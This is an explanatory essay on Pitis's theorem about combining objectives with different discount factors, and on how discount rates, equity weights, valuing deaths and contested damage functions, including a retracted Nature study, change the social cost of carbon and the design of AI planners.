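Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the planner multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. The work-and-play agent starts with weights of 1 and 1, and after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing once more before starting work is worth 2.68, so the agent works, as it had planned. The previous day, these two plans were worth 3.20 and 3.18. Both values have fallen by the 0.5 already gained from playing, so the order of the plans cannot change.

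In reinforcement learning terms, the combined reward is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the current situation and action. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective, not its whole past. If the discount factors are fixed, these numbers depend only on how much time has passed. Millner and Heal (2018) derived the same rule for groups of people five years earlier, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*.

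The rule steadily moves influence towards the most patient people. Suppose a planner starts with equal weights for two people whose pure time preferences are 0.1% and 1.5% a year, the figures that Stern and Nordhaus used. After a century the less patient person has 20% of the total weight, and after two centuries 6%. Pakhnin explains that when people consume separately in the standard growth model, every efficient plan that gives the most patient person any weight eventually leaves the less patient with almost nothing, however small the difference in patience.

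The theorem also leaves the planner's own discount factor, γ\*, undetermined, because the rule fixes only the ratio between the weights. Pitis suggests several ways to choose it, such as taking the highest individual factor, 0.9 in the example, or rescaling the weights at each step so that they always add up to one, which makes γ\* 0.7 on the first day. Pitis calls the choice "a normative question" and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work. The choice matters when the planner has to combine old weights with new ones, but it doesn't affect which plan the planner prefers on a particular day, since multiplying both weights by the same number preserves the order of the plans.

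### First-period dictatorship and equal treatment

A planner that follows this rule calculates every later weight from the first day's weights, and it keeps to the original plan even if people change their minds or their successors want something different. Economists call this first-period dictatorship. The result goes back to *On the foundations of intertemporal choice* (1978), in which Ferejohn and Page added a form of stationarity to Arrow's conditions for social choice and found that the first generation would decide everything.

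Later results are more negative. *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* proves that no method satisfies Arrow's conditions together with Ferejohn and Page's version of stationarity. Under a version that the paper presents as more suitable, the first generation decides, the second decides only where the first is indifferent, and so on in order of birth. *Impossibility results in the axiomatic theory of intertemporal choice* concludes that no discount rate, however low, can be fair under such assumptions. It tempers this criticism because discounting in practice is more specialised and varied than in the model.

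Consulting later generations at the outset is of limited help. If the planner gives every generation in an endless series some positive weight, the weights must add up to a finite total, so a finite number of early generations has nearly all of it. For example, if each generation gets half the weight of the one before, the first ten have 99.9% of the total. Pitis notes that when wellbeing has an upper limit, such a group can decide the whole future.

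Equal weights create a different problem, because treating generations equally can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose every second generation in an endless series has a wellbeing of 1 and the others have 0. If one of the zeros rises to 1, the Pareto principle ranks the new future higher, since one generation gains and none loses. But both futures contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so rearranging the generations can turn one future into the other. A planner that ignores the order of generations must therefore rank the two futures equally. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a conflict remains even if equal treatment covers only rearrangements of finitely many generations, provided the ranking must also be continuous, meaning that very small changes in wellbeing cannot make it jump.

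The work-and-play agent faces the same conflict if it maximises its long-run average and so treats every day alike. It then works every day, and its plan has a value of 3.00 as judged on any day. Playing on the first day only would raise the value judged on that day to 3.20 and leave the value judged on every later day at 3.00. The average over an endless future would not change, so the agent has no reason to make this improvement.

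These conflicts between Pareto and equal treatment arise only if the future is endless. If the number of generations is finite, a plain sum with equal weights satisfies both principles. Stern and colleagues (2018) recall that Arrow accepted Koopmans's argument against equal treatment "perhaps rather reluctantly", and derive an alternative that treats people equally while allowing for an uncertain population. First-period dictatorship is harder to avoid by assuming a finite future, because even a fifty-year plan can bind people who have come to disagree with it.

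### Forgetting past preferences gradually

Pitis thinks that people alive now "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors" and therefore gives up a little dynamic consistency. At each step the planner updates every weight by the rule

new weight = m × (old weight × γᵢ / γ\*) + (1 − m) × current weight

where γᵢ is the person's discount factor and the current weight is the one they would get if planning started today. The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past the planner keeps. At m = 1 the first day decides for ever, and at m = 0 the planner starts afresh at every step.

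To test the rule, Pitis changes the work-and-play agent's preferences. Over the first ten days, its short-sighted wish to play gives way to a wish to play occasionally, with a discount factor of 0.9. The last column of the table shows each resulting plan's value by the standards of the first day.

| m | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
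| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1.00 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With m = 0.90, the first day's planner loses about 3% of the value it could have had, and the new preferences still take over after two weeks. The loss is small because the first planner discounts the distant future. It would be larger if the original objective gave the distant future nearly full weight, a position the impartial arguments about time support.

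The theorem does not determine m, and the effect of a given m depends on the length of the step. With m = 0.98, the founders' preferences could still supply 13% of the weight after a century of yearly steps, but practically none after a century of monthly steps. A higher γ\* also makes old preferences lose influence faster, because it shrinks all their weights relative to the current ones.

### Which condition to give up

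Millner and Heal argue that earlier researchers confused dynamic consistency with stationarity, which concerns the ranking of plans on a single day, and with time invariance, which means that the planner ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date. Any two of these three properties imply the third. Since a group that gives weight to different discount factors cannot have stationarity, it cannot have both dynamic consistency and time invariance.

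Millner and Heal use two stories to show that the better choice between time invariance and dynamic consistency depends on the case. In the first, Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner sees two women of 70 with equal claims and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, and a dynamically consistent planner would leave her money alone. In the second story, successive generations decide how much of a nation's oil to extract. Each generation will probably follow its own opinions, so Millner and Heal find time invariance a more plausible description of this case, though they do not claim that it is right.

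The history-based rule is more attractive for a fixed group of people than for a series of generations, and a plan for a century resembles the oil example more than the inheritance example. Ada has less claim on what remains because she has already enjoyed her share. An impatient person born in 2090 has not enjoyed anything yet, so it is hard to see why the planner should give them less weight because impatient people in 2030 got what they wanted.

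Experiments have not settled which property people value. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked subjects to choose payments for others whose discount factors the experimenters had set. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made each choice once and could never revise a plan, so the results are evidence against stationarity but provide little evidence about dynamic consistency. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejected a single shared discount factor with fixed weights but found considerable support for weights that shift over time.

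Others would weaken the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Pakhnin describes a proposal by Feng and Ke under which the planner must follow a preference only when every person in every generation shares it. In the earlier example, both living people preferred 11, 4 and 16 to the steady plan. But an impatient person in the second period would object to getting 4 instead of 10, so a planner with a discount factor of 0.5 may choose the steady plan. This change seems sensible for long-term decisions, since agreement among people alive today may only show that they are all willing to shift the burden to later generations. *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency* (Billot and Qu, 2021) also recovers consistency by adapting unanimity, together with an assumption of perfect altruism.

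Another option is to give up the weighted sum. Pakhnin reports that Chambers and Echenique keep unanimity and stationarity by judging each plan by its value to the person who values it least. This method still needs a common scale for comparing people's values, and whoever is hardest to please can determine the result.

A group may be able to tolerate some inconsistency if it has a good procedure for dealing with it. *Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) shows that although a planner may later want to abandon an efficient plan, the plan is "renegotiation proof", meaning that no later change would have everyone's agreement. A planner that needed unanimous consent to change its plan would therefore keep to it. But this rule gives every member a veto and would work poorly if the facts changed. Millner and Healey (2018) compare committees that add up their members' preferences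 with committees that take a majority vote on consumption in each period, and find that the voting committees can do better in empirically plausible cases.

### What follows for AI systems

Pitis's theorem applies to a system only if the objectives it combines have different discount factors. The undiscounted GCAM-Gym score, for instance, cannot cause this kind of reversal. Pitis observes that work on combining reinforcement-learning tasks has assumed equal discount factors without justification. Assuming equal factors prevents the inconsistency, but it replaces the affected people's own time preferences with a number chosen by the designer.

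The case for impartiality between generations gives a reason to use one low δ for everyone. Pitis leaves open the possibility of an "objective" time preference of this kind. Such a preference would remove the conflict, but only by overruling many of the people the planner is supposed to serve.

A designer also cannot learn from an impossibility theorem how often the conflict will arise or how much value will be lost when it does. The work-and-play agent loses two thirds of the available value because it faces the same choice every day and can always postpone work again. A planner that made one irreversible decision would lose nothing this way. Pitis leaves measuring the loss from ignoring history to later research.

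The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. People affected by a climate plan may disagree about how much warming to expect as well as how much later harm matters, and Harsanyi's result fails if each person judges the plan by their own forecast. To fix this, Pitis proposes applying the planner's probabilities to everyone, which is reasonable only if the planner is better informed.

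The theorem concerns definite rankings, but language models choose their outputs partly at random. Pitis extends the theorem to systems that choose higher-scoring options more often, and concludes that for practical purposes the same conflict arises whenever the objectives they combine may have different discount factors. Pitis bases this extension on how engineers build such systems and does not argue that choosing at random this way is rational.

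## Climate models rerun with one ethical setting changed

The century-long case had a single loss on a single date, but a climate model adds up losses across many countries and several centuries, so the effect of an ethical setting on the total is hard to guess. Barrage and Nordhaus define the social cost of carbon as the derivative of the model's objective function with respect to emissions, or how much the objective changes when emissions rise slightly. Changing the objective therefore changes the social cost of carbon even if the warming, floods and deaths stay the same. Several research groups have measured the effect of ethical settings by keeping the science fixed, changing a setting and rerunning the model.

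### Changing the discount rate

Rennert and colleagues built a model called GIVE, which covers 184 countries up to 2300 and includes deaths from heat and cold, lost harvests, energy costs and sea-level rise. They ran it 10,000 times, each time with different values for growth, emissions, the climate and the damage, and calculated the social cost of carbon at four discount rates.

| Discount rate in the first decade | δ | η | Average cost per ton | Range of the middle 90% of runs |
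|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.57 | $80 | $12 to $197 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.42 | $118 | $23 to $280 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.24 | $185 | $44 to $413 |
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $308 | $94 to $626 |

These results come from one model, although Zito Guerriero and colleagues describe the $80 and the $308 as averages over studies. Each discount rate also combines two settings, δ and η, which Rennert and colleagues chose to fit the past behaviour of interest rates. δ accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.5 percentage points between the first row and the last, and η for the rest, so the nearly fourfold increase reflects more than pure time preference.

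The table shows how much the choice of values matters, but no further run could show which choice is right. Someone who accepts the values in the first row should use $80, and someone who accepts those in the last should use $308. Uncertainty about the economy, the climate and the damage also affects the estimate. At a discount rate of 2%, it makes the top of the range more than nine times the bottom.

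Rennert and colleagues also traced, step by step, the increase from $44 in an older version of DICE to their own $185. They attribute 74% of the increase to the lower discount rate, which they changed last. If lowering the rate had the same proportional effect at the start, changing it first would have raised the figure from $44 to about $102, which is 41% of the total increase. The share attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps, so the ratio between two runs is a safer measure.

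Comparing different authors' published figures is less reliable still. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues, 2018) reports about $8 a ton for Nordhaus and $85 for Stern, and attributes the gap mainly to ethics. But when Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, applied both men's discounting to one recent model, Stern's figure was only 4 times Nordhaus's. Slower growth may partly explain the smaller ratio. Their parameters give discount rates 3.4 percentage points apart when growth is 2% a year, but 2.3 points apart when it is 0.9%, which is close to the long-run average in the newer projections.

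### The three jobs of η

In the welfare sum, the single parameter η sets the planner's aversion to inequality among people alive at the same time, its discounting of richer future people and its aversion to risk. A dollar lost by someone with $100 counts 100^η times as much as a dollar lost by someone with $10,000. That is the same amount when η is 0, 100 times as much when η is 1 and 10,000 times as much when η is 2. The same formula applies to risk. If people's income in 2100 could be either $50,000 or $150,000, then at η = 2 a dollar lost in the poorer outcome counts nine times as much as one lost in the richer.

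Many studies use η only for time. Modellers can average consumption across people, and Zito Guerriero and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for risk, in which modellers average over the possible futures before applying the utility function. GIVE keeps risk aversion but does not account for inequality between countries when it adds up damage.

Raising η can make climate damage count for more or for less, depending on what η is used for. Suppose a planner asks an average American to pay a dollar today to prevent a one-dollar loss to somebody else in 100 years. Pure time preference is zero, and everyone's income grows by 2% a year, so people will be about seven times richer by then. The table gives the weight of the later dollar.

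| Use of η | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Time and inequality, victim's country now has 1/5 of US income | 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Time and inequality, victim's country now has 1/20 of US income | 1 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

In the last row, the victim a century from now is still poorer than the American is today, so a higher η makes the loss count for more. A higher η always makes the loss count for less if it applies only to time. Real incomes are more uneven than in this example, and *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty* points out that many people do not get richer when average income rises.

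### Adding equity weights

Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) ran GIVE with η applied to inequality between countries as well. They multiplied each country's losses by the equity weight

(y / y_US)^(−η)

where y is income per person in that country and y_US is the median income in the United States. At η = 1.4, a value that the US government suggested in 2023, a country with a third of the American income gets a weight of nearly 5.

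To isolate the effect of the weights, they compared weighted and unweighted runs that had the same δ and the same η for time and risk. The weights multiplied the social cost of carbon by roughly 4 to 10 for η between 1 and 1.5 (nearly 8 at η = 1.4), and by more than 25 at η = 2. With η at 1.4, lowering the rate of pure time preference, δ, from Nordhaus's 1.5% to Stern's 0.1% raised the weighted cost from $400 a ton to more than $1,300. That is a little over threefold, less than half the effect of adding the weights.

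In the runs, the weighted figure followed a U-shaped curve as η rose from zero. It first fell because losses to richer future people counted for less, then rose as losses in countries that remain poor came to dominate the total. Prest and colleagues expect weights for groups within countries to raise the figure further.

The eightfold increase depends on the choice of reference person, here an American with the median income. At η = 1.4, taking $1,300 from that person does as much harm as taking about $52 from someone with a tenth of the income. The cost of a ton of carbon would therefore fall from $1,300 to about $52 if the poorer person were the reference.

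Suppose a measure avoids a ton of emissions for $100. A planner using equity weights would approve it if the American pays and reject it if the poorer person does. An unweighted calculation with the same δ and η gives roughly $170 a ton, so it would approve the measure in both cases. Prest and colleagues compare the choice of reference person to a choice of units, which cannot change the decision as long as the planner weights costs and benefits the same way. A planner that used $1,300 as the carbon price everywhere, without weighting the costs, would charge poor people a price calculated for Americans.

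### Negishi weights in regional models

If a model with several regions simply adds up everyone's utility, with η above zero, its optimal policy moves money from rich regions to poor ones, where each dollar does more good. Many modellers regard such transfers as politically unrealistic and prevent them with Negishi weights. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, traces the weights to Negishi's 1960 theorem that maximising a suitably weighted sum of utilities gives the outcome of a competitive market.

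A Negishi weight is inversely proportional to the utility a person gets from an extra dollar. At η = 1, someone with $100 gets 100 times as much utility from a dollar as someone with $10,000, so the weights count the richer person's utility 100 times as heavily. The two effects cancel, and moving the dollar from one person to the other produces no gain in the model. The existing distribution of income therefore looks optimal however unequal it is, and a given loss counts the same whether it falls on the rich or the poor.

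The weights need not express any moral view if the model is only used to simulate markets. They become harder to defend when a government uses the results as advice. Lang cites Elizabeth Stanton's objection that such models treat an extra dollar as worth less to richer generations but not to richer regions. RICE, the regional counterpart of DICE, also recalculates the weights in every period, which distorts how much each region saves. A region that grows faster than the others gets a rising weight, which has the same effect as making it more patient.

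To measure the effect on climate policy, Lang reran RICE with equal weights on everyone's utility. With transfers still forbidden and a single global carbon price, the optimal price in 2025 was about 15% higher than under Negishi weights. When Lang let the price differ between regions, rich regions paid more and poor ones less, and total emissions over time were 21% lower than under Negishi weights. Lang's prices are those of the model's optimal policy, whereas Prest and colleagues calculated the damage from one more ton on an unoptimised path.

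The 15% increase is much smaller than the eightfold one, probably mainly because of who pays. Under a single world price, poor regions bear part of the cost of cutting emissions, so equal weights make both their climate losses and their policy costs count for more. Prest and colleagues state the damage in the money of an American payer, so their figure rises with the climate losses alone.

Lang likens Negishi weights to "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights to something close to "one person, one vote". Equal weights could have lowered the carbon price. Lang proves that they raise a uniform price only if poorer regions would prefer a higher price than richer regions do. In RICE this depends mostly on Africa, which has the highest damage from an extra ton of emissions and the fastest population growth. Africa's preferred price is more than twice that of the United States.

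Critics of different regional prices usually object that a uniform price achieves the same cut in emissions for less money. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that minimizing the total bill is a poor goal when some of the people paying it are much poorer than others. They accept that direct transfers would help the poor more effectively, but the case for a uniform price is weak if those transfers never happen.

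### Putting a price on deaths

Bressler's model uses the same climate and economic projections as GIVE but a different estimate of how warming affects death rates. It implies one additional death for every 7,309 tons of carbon dioxide, with 83% of these deaths in low and lower-middle-income countries. Bressler kept the deaths, other damage, δ and η fixed and changed only how the model values lives and money.

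| Valuation | Social cost of carbon in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deaths in proportion to national income | $237 |
| Every death at the world average value | $380 |
| Equity weights on all damage, average American as reference | $3,567 |
| The same, with extra priority for the wellbeing of the worse-off | $11,839 |

The first method starts from what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, about $10 million for each death avoided, and scales that value by each country's income per person. As a result, it counts one death in Ireland as much as 76 in Niger. Valuing all deaths equally raises the social cost of carbon by 60%.

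The last two rows are harder to compare with the first two because they value harm in dollars with an average American as the reference person. Bressler's equations show that, under certain settings, valuing all deaths equally is the same as applying equity weights with a person of world average income as the reference. Part of the jump from $380 to $3,567 therefore comes from changing the reference person. Equity weights account for a factor of 15 in the table's 50-fold range, and the rest comes from the extra priority for the worse-off, although Zito Guerriero and colleagues attribute the full range to equity weights.

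Equity weights do not guarantee that lives count equally, either. The first method makes the value of a death proportional to income, and the weight is proportional to income to the power −η. Multiplying them gives

income^(1−η)

which is the same for everyone only if η = 1. At η = 1.4, a death in Niger would count about 5.7 times as much as one in Ireland. A designer who wants a planner to value lives equally should write that into the objective directly and not rely on equity weights to produce it.

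### The potential-compensation test

The standard defence of unweighted sums comes from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. In 1939 they proposed that a policy is efficient if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never actually pay. The test seems to avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, because it depends only on whether the gains would cover the compensation. It also seems to justify income-based values for deaths, since people in poor countries would accept less money for a given risk.

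Zito Guerriero and colleagues explain Amartya Sen's objection that the test is either redundant or unacceptable. If the winners do pay, everyone gains and the Pareto principle is enough to recommend the policy. If they don't, the losers are worse off, and the fact that they could have been compensated doesn't help them. A factory owner in Ireland might gain more from emissions than it would take to compensate a family in Niger, but the family is still harmed if the owner doesn't pay.

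A defender can answer that climate policy should maximise the total and leave redistribution to tax and aid policy. That is reasonable inside a country with a working welfare state. Between countries, the transfers would have to be far larger than any that governments now pay, and most of the victims of today's emissions are not yet born.

Even if one accepts the compensation test, the usual figures do not pass it. Bressler points out that the models measure income by what it can buy locally, so a dollar of modelled income in Niger is not equivalent to a dollar transferred from Ireland at market exchange rates. A policy can therefore have a positive total in the model even though its winners could not compensate its losers.

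In *The value of life in the social cost of carbon*, Broome (2024) concludes that comparisons of wellbeing are unavoidable and suggests basing them on a good that is worth about the same to everyone, such as a year of healthy life. If a healthy year is worth $50,000 to one person and $1,000 to another, a dollar to the second should count 50 times as much. Broome admits that the assumption of equal worth is only approximate.

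Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, propose that analysts report the number of deaths before putting any price on them. This lets readers see the assumptions about value, but the count also depends on such assumptions. Bressler's figure of one death per 7,309 tons gives a death in 2290 the same weight as one next year, and an 85-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. Broome's measure of healthy years would distinguish the 85-year-old's death from the child's.

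### Risk and population

Using a single η for all three purposes forces the planner to be equally averse to risk and inequality. Fleurbaey and colleagues see no reason why the two should match, since aversion to risk should mainly reflect how people feel about their own risks, whereas aversion to inequality is an ethical judgement about distribution. The standard sum cannot separate them because, by Harsanyi's theorem, it is the only formula that respects individual attitudes to risk while the planner maximises an expected value.

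An alternative is to assess each person's prospects first and then judge how unequal they are. Suppose a planner can give two people 45 units each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 100 and which gets nothing. If neither person minds risk, the coin toss is worth 50 to each, so the planner tosses the coin. After the toss, one person has 100 units and the other has none, and a planner that penalizes inequality will rank that outcome below the 45 each it could have chosen.

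Fleurbaey and colleagues prefer to judge the inequality in each possible future before weighing the risk. This avoids the predictable regret, but it can mean rejecting a gamble that everyone affected would accept. If the calculation covers all generations, today's decision can even depend on how well our ancestors lived.

The choice between adding up wellbeing and averaging it also matters when warming changes the number of people. Suppose warming means that 9 billion people live in some later century instead of 10 billion, with no change in their average wellbeing. Total wellbeing is 10% lower, but an objective that uses the average records no loss. This choice rarely matters in climate models because most take the population as given, and dividing total wellbeing by a fixed number of people doesn't change the social cost of carbon.

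Adding up separate averages for each period gives different results from using the total, because a loss of $1 per person then counts the same whether 8 billion or 11 billion people suffer it. Fleurbaey and colleagues cite runs of DICE by Scovronick and colleagues in which a larger projected population raised the social cost of carbon much more under the total than under this kind of average. The effect was about as large as that of pure time preference.

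### What explains the spread in published figures

Another way to judge a setting's importance is to measure how much of the variation among published estimates it explains. Zito Guerriero and colleagues report that Moore and colleagues (2024) attributed 25% of the variance to discount rates. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds that raising pure time preference by one percentage point lowers an estimate by $112 per ton of carbon, or about $31 per ton of carbon dioxide. Raising η by 1 lowers it by about $12 per ton of carbon dioxide. A decrease from raising η would be expected if most studies use η to discount the future and not to account for inequality.

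Discounting can change the result fourfold but explains only 25% of the variance, partly because models also differ in their structure and in uncertain damage functions. The share also depends on how much researchers' choices differ, not just on how much each choice matters. If every study used a rate of 3%, discounting would explain none of the variance, although switching to 1.5% would still nearly quadruple the figure in GIVE. Equity weights are close to this situation, since few recent studies use them. Anyone who looks for important value choices only where published results disagree could easily miss one that almost every modeller made in the same way.

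## Statistical estimates of climate damage and the values inside them

The researchers who reran climate models with new ethical settings kept the original damage functions, but economists disagree about those too. Recent estimates of the output lost per degree of warming range from about 1% to more than 20%. Most of this dispute is factual, but a damage function also depends on decisions about which losses matter and how much evidence of harm to require.

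### From an assumed curve to regressions

In the first version of DICE, Nordhaus put the loss from 3°C of warming at 1.33% of output and assumed that losses grow with the square of the warming. DICE-2023 makes the same assumption, so its 3.1% loss at 3°C implies a 12.4% loss at 6°C. If losses grew with the cube of the warming instead, the same 3.1% would imply 24.8% at 6°C. At 1.5°C the two curves differ by only 0.4% of output, so they are hard to tell apart using the warming seen so far.

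Bilal and Stock (2025), in *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change*, describe two ways of grounding the curve in data. Researchers can work from the bottom up, estimating losses in farming, health and other areas separately and then adding them together, as Rennert and colleagues did in GIVE. Or they can work from the top down and estimate the effect of temperature on national income directly. A typical top-down study fits the equation

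growth in country i in year t = f(temperature) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect absorbs a country's lasting features, such as its institutions, and the year effect absorbs shocks that hit every country at once, such as a financial crisis. The remaining variation shows, for example, whether India grew more slowly than usual in years that were unusually hot for India. Studies of this kind typically find that a year 1°C hotter than normal lowers output by 1 to 3% in the short run. Many also find that extra heat helps cold countries and harms hot ones.

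These results describe the effects of weather, but a planner needs estimates of the effects of climate. A farmer who can do nothing about one unexpectedly hot summer may change crops if every summer is hot. The usual projections also add the same annual warming to every day of the year. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* that accounting for seasonal differences in warming raises projected mid-century damage by about 16%.

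### Lower income or slower growth

Suppose a permanently hotter climate costs a country 1% of its income in the first year. The first year's data look the same whether warming affects the level of output or its growth. If it affects the level, income stays 1% below what it would have been. If it affects growth, and growth falls from 2% a year to 1%, income after a century is 63% lower than it would have been.

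Bilal and Stock cite a 2015 study by Moore and Diaz in which a climate model gave a social cost of carbon of $33 a ton with level effects and $220 with growth effects. That gap is wider than the one between GIVE's estimates at discount rates of 3% and 1.5%.

Researchers have only a few decades of data for predicting effects over centuries, so they also need other evidence. One argument against growth effects is that if heat slowed growth permanently, incomes in hot and cold countries would have diverged much more than they have. Newell and colleagues compared 800 versions of the regression and found that those with level effects forecast better. Bilal and Stock conclude that the evidence favours level effects that persist, but say that any long-run estimate must mix theory with judgement.

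### Local and global temperature

Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that the standard regression misses most of the damage because the year effect removes anything that happens to all countries together. If warm oceans cut every country's output by 5% one year, and a country that was also hot locally lost a further 1%, the regression would detect only the 1%.

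They therefore measured how world output responds to global temperature. They isolated temperature shocks, which are departures from the long-run trend that last about two years and have causes such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions, and tracked income per person for ten years afterwards. In data for 173 countries since 1960, a shock scaled up to 1°C lowered income by 14% after six years (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%). In a longer series for 43 countries since 1860, the loss peaked at 18%. Because temperature stayed only about half a degree higher in the years after a shock, they estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower income by 22% based on the shorter series and 34% based on the longer one.

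A growth model in which warming reaches 3°C by 2100 gives a social cost of carbon above $1,200 a ton when fitted to the newer data, with a confidence interval from $399 to $2,015, but only $149 when fitted to local temperature. Lowering the discount rate to about 1% roughly doubles the higher figure, to more than $2,500. In this comparison, the factual question of how much damage warming does affects the estimate more than the ethical question of how much to discount the future.

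Bilal and Känzig argue that such large losses are not already obvious because they arrive in small steps and are hidden by the economy's ordinary ups and downs. They calculate that world income per person would be over 20% higher today without the warming since 1960, and they attribute about half of the effect of global temperature to extreme heat, drought, wind and rain. Still, the evidence is limited because there is only one global temperature record. The newer data cover 60 years, or about thirty separate two-year periods, and the actual temperature shocks were a fraction of a degree.

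The choice of damage estimate can change a planner's whole strategy. *Balancing Growth in a Warming World* (Bilal, Ingrand and Känzig, 2026) finds that if damage is low, the best policy allows 3 to 8°C of warming per century and improves welfare by only 1%. If damage is high, the best policy limits warming to 0.4°C per century and improves welfare by 26%. Published estimates fall in both the low and high damage ranges.

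### Uzbekistan and the central banks' scenarios

*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, *Nature*, April 2024) gave another unusually high estimate. It used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions and included rainfall and daily temperature swings as well as average temperature. It projected a 19% loss of world income within 26 years regardless of future emissions, and a 62% loss by 2100 if emissions were high.

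The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) adopted this damage function seven months later. The NGFS is a group of central banks and financial supervisors that publishes climate scenarios to help banks and regulators assess risk. In an overview of the new scenarios, the NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses for 2050 had risen from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%, mainly because the new function let the effects of a climate shock last up to ten years. It also warned users that the estimates were very uncertain and that they left out tipping points and long-term adaptation.

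The study's damage estimates depended heavily on data from one country, Uzbekistan. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports that Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang repeated the analysis many times, leaving out one country each time. Removing most countries made little difference, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss fell from 62% to 23% for 2100 and from 19% to 6% for 2050. The data showed Uzbek output falling by almost 90% in 2000, whereas World Bank figures put the country's worst year in four decades at a decline of 0.2%.

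The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where the study's authors work, explained the cause in *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). Figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices, which created a false jump where they were joined to data from a second source. The authors corrected the figures, dropped growth rates that spanned two sources and added a control for trends unrelated to climate. Their mid-century damage estimate then fell only from 19% to 17%. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method to recover the original answer.

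Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the study overstated its precision. The economies of neighbouring regions tend to grow and shrink together, so 1,600 regions provide much less information than 1,600 independent cases. Allowing for correlation within 500 km widened the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this adjustment still left out strong links between more distant regions. The authors retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. They planned to submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

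On the same day, the NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account and promised an updated method for its next scenarios, due at the end of 2026. A cover note from the NGFS (2025) lists the affected results, which include national and regional figures that modellers had derived from the global runs. A bank that used a regional loss figure from the scenarios could not learn from the uncertainty warnings how much that figure depended on the data from Uzbekistan. Somebody had to refit the function to the original data to find out.

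### Whether history can identify the relation

*The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* (Curtin and Burgess, 2026) argues that even with better data, estimates of climate damage would still depend on researchers' assumptions. The effect of temperature on the economy differs between countries, and it changes within each country as people get richer and buy air conditioning. But there is only one observation per country per year. If the effect can differ in every country and every year, there are as many effects to estimate as observations. Researchers therefore have to assume some of the variation away, and their choice of assumptions affects the result.

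El Salvador and Iraq have about the same average temperature. Pielke (2026) reports in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics* that Curtin and Burgess found warmer years go with higher output in El Salvador and lower output in Iraq. A regression that pools all countries averages these opposite effects. Disasters unrelated to the weather can also strongly influence it, such as the Rwandan genocide, which happened in a hot year. In an online summary, Curtin reports that removing six of more than 6,000 observations from one famous study shrank its estimated effect by about a quarter.

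Curtin also objects that Bilal and Känzig must treat a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño as equivalent to a tenth of a degree from greenhouse gases, though El Niño affects rainfall and winds differently. He says that their results for the newer data are sensitive to El Niño, but Bilal and Känzig report similar estimates after excluding it. The results for the older data are more robust in Curtin's tests, but those data leave out many of the countries most exposed to climate change.

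Pielke goes further and denies that there is any real relation between temperature and GDP to estimate, since nobody experiences average temperature or GDP. That seems too strong, because heatwaves raise a city's death rate even though nobody experiences the city's average temperature. An average effect can be real and still be a poor predictor of the effect in a particular country or in a much hotter century.

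In reply, EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports separate evidence of losses of the same order as those found by Kotz and colleagues, based on data without the Uzbek error. This agreement offers some reassurance about data mistakes, but not about assumptions the studies share.

Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, devised a more direct test using growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The forecasters know a great deal about each economy but do not systematically use climate projections. If hot countries grew more slowly only for reasons other than temperature, the forecasts should show the same relationship with temperature as actual growth does. In one well-known regression, temperature was related to actual growth but not to forecasts made a year or more ahead. This supports a real effect of temperature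 on growth, although it does not show that the effect is the same everywhere.

They then took nine damage functions, added each one's predicted losses to IMF forecasts for 2011 to 2019 and checked whether the forecasts improved. The average error was 6.25% of income per person. The best function, based on a synthesis of earlier studies, reduced it by 0.36 percentage points, and the one from DICE-2023 reduced it by 0.06. Bilal and Känzig's function increased it by 0.25. But subtracting the IMF's average optimism, without using any climate data, reduced the error by 0.56 points. A function that predicts losses everywhere can therefore score well because the IMF tends to expect too much growth.

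The test is evidence against the largest estimates over periods of about five years. Emmerling and colleagues add that it does not necessarily invalidate projections for the long term, where small yearly effects could build up. A planner would do better to assign probabilities to several damage functions than to adopt the most recent one.

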